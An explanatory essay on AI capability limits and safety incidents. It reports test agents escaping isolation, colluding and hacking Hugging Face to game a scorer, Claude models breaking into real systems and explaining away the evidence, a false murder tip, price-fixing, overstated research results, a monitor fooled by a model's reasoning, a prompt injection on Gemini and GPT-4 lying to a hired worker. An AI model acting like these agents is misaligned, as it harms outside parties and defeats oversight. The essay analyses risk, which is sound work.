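The leading models now cope well with pictures of matrix puzzles, but they are much worse at ordinary scenes.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about photographs and short videos that people can answer almost immediately, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. Models answer in their own words and must get every required point right. In October 2026, twenty people scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Scale Labs, which publishes the test's rankings, has since put Google's Gemini 4 Argon first at 55.4%, a lead well within the margin of error.

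The models' mistakes follow Moravec's pattern. Guo and colleagues sorted more than 8,500 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to misreading something visible, 41% to missing something the scene implied, and only 5% to faulty logic, the kind of failure a matrix test is designed to detect.

But the gap is closing quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% on the same questions, and Astra came out about two months later. The human score is also slightly inflated, because the team kept only 15% of its draft questions and required every reviewer to agree on the answer, which removed many questions that people would have disagreed about.

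*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. Counting was the weakest skill. Astra, the best model, solved 65.6% of the questions overall and 27.5% of the counting questions, even though it got credit if any of three attempts was right. The team had first removed questions that models already found easy, so the overall score doesn't mean that Astra misses a third of what people see.

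### Robots in unfamiliar places

Robots also have to act on what they see. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models on 84 simulated tasks that involved handling objects, walking, driving and flying. In October 2026, Astra completed 16 of them, or 19%, and all the tested models together completed 21. The models could write programs to measure distances and plan movements, but they often failed to finish the task. Sometimes a robot arm reached the right position after dropping the object it was supposed to be holding, and sometimes the model stopped because it wrongly judged the task complete. The simulation also paused while a model worked out its next action, which made the tasks easier than they would be in the real world, where objects keep moving.

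Household tests show similar weaknesses. For *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) copied a room in a real home into a simulator and rearranged it into 50 layouts. In some tests, the robot gets only a general aim, such as getting ready for guests, and must work out what to do. Systems trained to control a robot's movements did poorly on these tests even when they could handle the objects. Adding a coding agent to plan the work helped considerably. Performance was worse in the real home than in the simulator, but the ranking of the systems stayed much the same.

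Success in one home also doesn't reliably predict success in another. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Gemma, one of Google's freely downloadable models, in simulated homes with connected appliances. Gemma passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed nine of them in at least one of ten other homes. In eight of the other homes, someone was cooking on the stove, and Gemma switched it off in seven of them.

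Robots do much better on jobs they have practised. In *WLA³* (2026), a real robot averaged 81.9% on six tasks it had been trained for, even when researchers changed the lighting, background and positions of objects. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), programs controlling a simulated robot improved at some tasks after a round of revision, even in new layouts. Success at stacking bowls rose from 0% to 86.4%, and at fastening screws from 9.1% to 81.8%. But success at inserting a key rose only from 0% to 18.2%, and at putting away a laptop and headphones it stayed at 0%.

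A single model now shows the contrast Moravec described. The first row of the table, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, covers research-level mathematics problems that would take specialists a long time.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Understand a scene at a glance | 53.6% |
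| HumanSightBench, counting | Count things in a picture | 27.5% |
| RobotWorld | Control simulated robots | 19% |

A takeover by AI-controlled robots is not a concern for now, but it is harder to say how many kinds of serious harm require a physical body.

### When the work needs hands

Biology provides the best evidence that hands-on skill matters. Language models do well on written tests about laboratory work, and many people fear that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people do the laboratory work itself.

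Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions.

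Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In exit surveys, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much of the difficulty lies in movements that are easier to watch than to read about.

However, the trial leaves open whether AI made a difference, because so few people finished that the researchers couldn't have detected a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the unaided rate to more than two and a half times that rate. There were signs of a small benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance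 of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Among the people without AI, those who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning, a skill that IQ tests measure, were more likely to succeed at growing cells. People who are good at abstract puzzles also seem to be better at learning practical laboratory work, perhaps because they can apply their reasoning with their own hands. The models were good at such puzzles too, but they relied on people to do the physical work.

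AI helps beginners more with biology tasks done on a computer than with lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hands-on skill therefore seems to be a barrier, at least for beginners using the models of 2025. That barrier protects much less against a trained biologist, who already has the skill and may only need help with the design.

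Automated laboratories could weaken the barrier further. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and ran ordinary chemical reactions from written requests, though people still had to move some of the materials by hand. The same method may not work for making a virus, which is far more delicate than simple chemistry.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

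An AI system doesn't need a body to attack a computer network. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Without being asked to, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models.

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents, each a separate copy of a model working on its own test. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

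OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents began looking for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but still joined in.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control over one group of machines, and downloaded four private collections of code. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day.

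GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, scored 30.0% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where ordinary people scored 93.1%. The other model, which OpenAI had built for internal research and which did most of the work, has no published score on that test. Good eyesight probably would not have made much difference, because almost everything in a computer network is text or can be turned into text, which is what a language model handles best. We can therefore infer very little from a model's difficulty in counting eggs about how well it can find its way around someone's servers.

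The attack may even have been easier because the agents had no bodies. People would immediately notice 700 robots walking up to an office, but the developer of these 700 agents did not discover the intrusion they caused until nearly a week after it ended. Software agents also cost little to copy, and the copies can share what they learn in seconds.

OpenAI and METR agree on the main facts, so there is little doubt about the break-in itself, but the evidence has limits. METR had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the records, and says that these systems were often unreliable. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation would cover, and could remove confidential details from the published report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise. Some LessWrong readers objected that three people with a narrow brief could not give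 a truly independent account.

The incident caused no deaths or physical damage, and it fell far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But it showed that AI systems with no body can break into a real company without anyone telling them to.

### From software to the physical world

Much of the damage people can do to one another already starts with software. In June 2024, criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments, and one later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. People carried out the attack, but the hospitals' own staff, who depended on the computers to do their jobs, had already done every physical step it required.

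An AI system could affect the physical world by persuading people to act. Two studies from 2024 demonstrated parts of this. Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo talk to 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked on a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, the same rate as for emails by human experts. The rate for ordinary junk mail was 12%. Talking someone into serious violence is much harder than correcting a false belief or getting a click, and it is conjecture that AI could do it reliably.

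An AI system that pays people to do tasks doesn't need to convince them of much. In 2023, the group that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve one of the picture puzzles that keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. A researcher had to operate the website for GPT-4, so it did not act fully independently, but the test shows how a system with weak perception can hire a person to see for it. A dangerous project could in principle be divided into errands that each look harmless, though no public experiment has shown an AI system managing such a project from start to finish.

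AI systems can order goods, too. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and emailed people at a partner company, Andon Labs, who bought the goods and filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some things for less than they cost. But buying many dangerous materials requires a licence or a check on the buyer, and we can only guess whether an AI system could get past those checks without a human accomplice.

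The most direct route to serious harm is through computer-controlled equipment. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking control of the grid operators' computers. In 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used a calendar invitation with hidden instructions to make Google's Gemini assistant open the shutters and turn on the boiler in a real flat. An AI system attacking industrial equipment by itself is still conjecture, but Astra's hacking results make it more plausible than it was a year ago.

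Weak robotics offers the most protection against the worst outcome, in which an AI system kills everyone. An AI system runs on chips that people make and electricity that people supply, and its data centres need technicians to replace broken parts. If it killed everyone in 2026, it would soon stop working, so a system that planned far ahead would have a strong reason to keep people alive until robots could do those jobs. This dependence is a reason to doubt that today's AI could replace humanity, but it does not protect against blackmail, blackouts or a system that pursues a short-term goal without considering what happens next. It will also last only as long as robots remain bad at maintenance work, and fastening screws is one of the tasks at which they have improved most.

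## Does poor practical judgement make a system safer?

To take power from people, an AI system would need practical judgement as well as robots to look after its chips. It would have to carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it, judging which approaches had failed, what to try next and when to wait. If current systems lack that judgement, they may be less dangerous than their test scores suggest.

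The opposing claim is that AI systems with high skill and poor judgement cause accidents. An opinion article in ITWeb argues that AI can cause major harm without ambitions of its own, because "giving an unreliable AI system access, authority and insufficient oversight can be enough". If so, the danger grows as people connect AI systems to more of the world.

### Judgement in a long plan

Something nearly always goes wrong in a long plan. Suppose a plan has n stages, each stage goes wrong with probability p, and the planner notices and repairs a proportion r of the problems. If any unrepaired problem ruins the plan, the chance of success is

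(1 − p(1 − r))<sup>n</sup>

If a plan has 30 stages and a 20% chance of trouble at each, a planner that never repairs anything succeeds about 0.1% of the time. A planner that repairs half its problems succeeds 4% of the time, and one that repairs nine in ten succeeds 55% of the time. Opponents make trouble more likely at each stage, so when people resist a plan, its success depends even more on the share of problems the planner can repair.

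Nobody can safely test an AI system on a long campaign against real opponents. Scientific research is a partial substitute, since it takes days or weeks and most ideas fail. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on this method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

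The test used only one human method, and few human researchers could invent one as good on demand. The models' write-ups are better evidence of poor judgement because they overstated the results, and a planner that mistakes a failure for a success has no reason to change its plan.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked more closely at the decisions that agents make. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

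The agents proposed directions much like the human researchers' own, so their ideas were not the main problem, but they ruled those directions out after trying them on small or artificial data sets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

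Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures don't seem limited to one model. Nearly all of the failures recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a related weakness. Results from a benchmark based on a complex board game suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from experience.

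AI companies describe their own models' research more favourably. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in work that Claude can now handle. Both companies have an interest in making these claims. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document on GPT-5.6 doesn't mention the work on Luna.

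The companies' claims may still be compatible with the two rejections. Agents have beaten human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small model. They do much worse when they have to decide what would count as success. Breaking into a computer is more like improving a fixed score, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. The research tests are therefore more reassuring about the risk of an AI system gaining political influence, say, than about the risk of one attacking a network.

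### Claude's shop

Running a small business also takes judgement. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's office, starting with $1,000, and lost about a fifth of it. It did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also gave a discount to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers, and told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer.

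In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second trial. Newer models, with better tools for tracking costs and orders, ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The models still sometimes showed poor judgement. One was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that such contracts have been illegal in the United States since 1958.

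Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shops, also runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending business for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with roughly $5,500 for the previous best model. But it promised a refund that it never sent, and it organised price-fixing in a version with rival sellers. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Fable 5 later reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical. Andon Labs had told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to make money, and no real person lost any money, so the result doesn't show how a model would treat actual customers.

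The shops show that practical judgement has at least two parts. One is effectiveness, or choosing actions that work. The other is restraint, which includes knowing when to stop, when to ask and what not to do. A system that becomes more effective without gaining restraint is more dangerous than one that lacks both. The 2025 shopkeeper had little of either, and the main harm was to its own bank balance.

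### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. On 9 September the company disclosed a fourth case and published a long analysis of the models' behaviour. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the real internet open to it.

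Claude Mythos 5's case was the most serious. The model published harmful software on the public site where programmers get most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that check new software, and the model used login details from one of them to enter that company's database. It kept writing that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen, piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only about 1% of its actions.

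So Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet but mostly didn't. Anthropic then reran the moment when the model committed to publishing the software, with stronger signs that the site was real. The share of runs in which it said the site might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the connection was real kept it from using the site. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped it 90% of the time when it came just before the decision, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model failed partly because it misread the situation, but more because it pursued the task too hard.

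An unreleased research model lost its target when the test's machine shut down on schedule. It spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into another organisation's system, believing it was a target for other contestants. Unlike Mythos 5, it stopped when it recognised a real company's name. That may have been luck, because it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point.

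Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and knew it was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. It then downloaded users' records and deleted an account. The same mistake occurred in three other runs, involving the same company. When Anthropic asked the model who had given permission, and whether that permission covered a real company, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

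In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, realised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times over the rest of the run, but it also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. It showed good judgement in recognising that the task was impossible, but poor judgement in turning to other people's computers instead of doing nothing.

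| Model | Main failure | What stopped it in reruns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Pursued the task too hard and explained away the evidence | A reminder of the limits just before it acted (90% of runs) |
| Research model | Misread the real internet as a replica | Permission to give up, at the point when it lost its target (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Assumed that it had permission | A clear note forbidding access (100%) |
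| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Carried on after failing to quit | Anthropic did no rerun |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says it relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. The ITWeb article criticises the phrase "gone rogue" because people gave the systems their access and permissions. That is a fair point about responsibility, and Anthropic agrees that a properly isolated test would have prevented the break-ins. But the models' behaviour also mattered, because the open connection would have done no harm if they had stopped when they found it.

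### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes a larger set of failures, which Anthropic says had minimal impact and were much less serious than the four break-ins. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server by exploiting a flaw in the server's software, and got round limits on data and on its own tools. Most cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026).

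The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. On 18 July it was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form and wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page did not describe a suspect.

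Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, but the police system marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

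If so, the failure came from misreading what the action meant. A person with the same instructions would know that detectives might spend days on a false lead. Haiku 4.5 made a similar error in another test, where it had to stop before finally submitting a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

### Would more intelligence help?

A more intelligent model would probably make fewer mistakes like Haiku 4.5's, which came from not knowing how a web page worked or what using it would do.

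The break-ins are less encouraging, because Mythos 5 is far more capable than Haiku 4.5 and could already recognise the real internet. Greater reasoning ability can also produce more convincing justifications for reckless behaviour. Anthropic gave the record of the incident to an AI monitor for reckless behaviour, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

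Greater intelligence does not reliably cure excessive persistence. Anthropic gave models a simulated hacking test that had no permitted solution and counted the runs in which each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. The rate was 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for the more capable Mythos 5, and 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, which was more capable still. The comparison between models is useful even though the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they said the environment was simulated.

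Training seems to explain more of the difference. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on some tasks that it could not legitimately finish, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Staff found the other version more pleasant to use, and Anthropic released that one, but it now thinks that leaving those tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a copy of the half-finished model on a wider range of such tasks and scored how far the copy distorted evidence to suit its task, on a scale from 1 to 10. The copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Training can therefore change a model's restraint a good deal without any deliberate change in its intelligence.

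Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* says Anthropic is also removing training tasks that reward workarounds. Those tasks may have taught models to persist in situations where they should stop.

Greater intelligence does not correct a harmful goal, and Bostrom argues that it makes a system better at reaching one. None of the four break-ins is clear evidence of such a goal. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide what had happened. The price-fixing comes closer, but a person had given the models the goal of making money, and they went wrong in how they pursued it.

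Simulations provide some evidence of bad aims. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models that acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or trying to influence a human colleague. As in the earlier blackmail experiments, the researchers designed the situations to find such behaviour, so the cases show that it can happen but not how often it would.

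### Accidents and deliberate harm

The number of accidents depends both on how careful AI systems are and on how many tasks people give them. Suppose a company's agents do 2 million tasks a month and cause real damage in 1 out of every 100,000, which is 20 accidents a month. If the next model causes damage a quarter as often per task, but the company gives it ten times as many tasks, the number rises to 50.

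Anthropic's searches give a rough idea of how much the setting matters. The company looked through about 481 million records of its models' activity and found seven runs that involved a break-in, or about 1 in 69 million. Six of those runs were part of the three incidents disclosed in July. They came from about 141,000 hacking tests in which Anthropic thought the model might have been able to reach the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. Internet access only partly explains the higher rate, since those tests also told the model to attack something. But a system that is nearly always harmless in a closed setting can be much less so in an open one. The reporter.gr article *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* quotes a statement in which Anthropic warns that the same behaviours could do far more damage as models become more powerful.

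Deliberate harm can start with a person or with the AI system. A person who misuses a model can make up for its poor judgement, for example by noticing that an approach has failed, so competent criminals may need only the model's technical skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to misuse Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and surveillance.

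Poor judgement gives more protection against a system with a harmful plan of its own. An agent that drops its best ideas within ten hours, overstates its results and rarely changes direction is unlikely to outmanoeuvre governments for months. Poor judgement gives less protection against short attacks with a clear measure of success. The same kinds of model that gave up too early on research kept hacking for 10 to 34 hours, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

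On present evidence, poor judgement makes an AI system less likely to carry out a long, deliberate campaign, but it does little to prevent misuse and makes accidents more likely. Unlike the other two, accidents require no harmful intention from anyone, and every new connection to an AI system creates more opportunities for them.

### Signs that the balance is changing

The protection against long campaigns would start to disappear if agents began to abandon failing approaches, start again and report their results accurately. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, and it would be a clear warning if the original authors accepted an agent's work. Agents are already getting better at long jobs. Claude Fable 5.2 completes more than twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index as its predecessor.

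The most useful evidence about accidents would come from tasks that a model can't finish within the rules. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary programming work, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did. That is a large improvement in restraint, at least on tests that Anthropic designed after the incidents.

A count of real incidents would be harder to interpret. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, so it should report fewer break-ins from them even if its models' judgement stays the same. Researchers would need the rate of harmful actions per task among systems that still have access.

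A shift from accidents to deliberate harm would probably show up as concealment, cooperation between copies against their instructions, or aims that persist after the task ends. Anthropic found none of these in its four cases, but one of its tests is worth repeating with newer models. When its researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be doing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when they told it that the operators would not read the answer.
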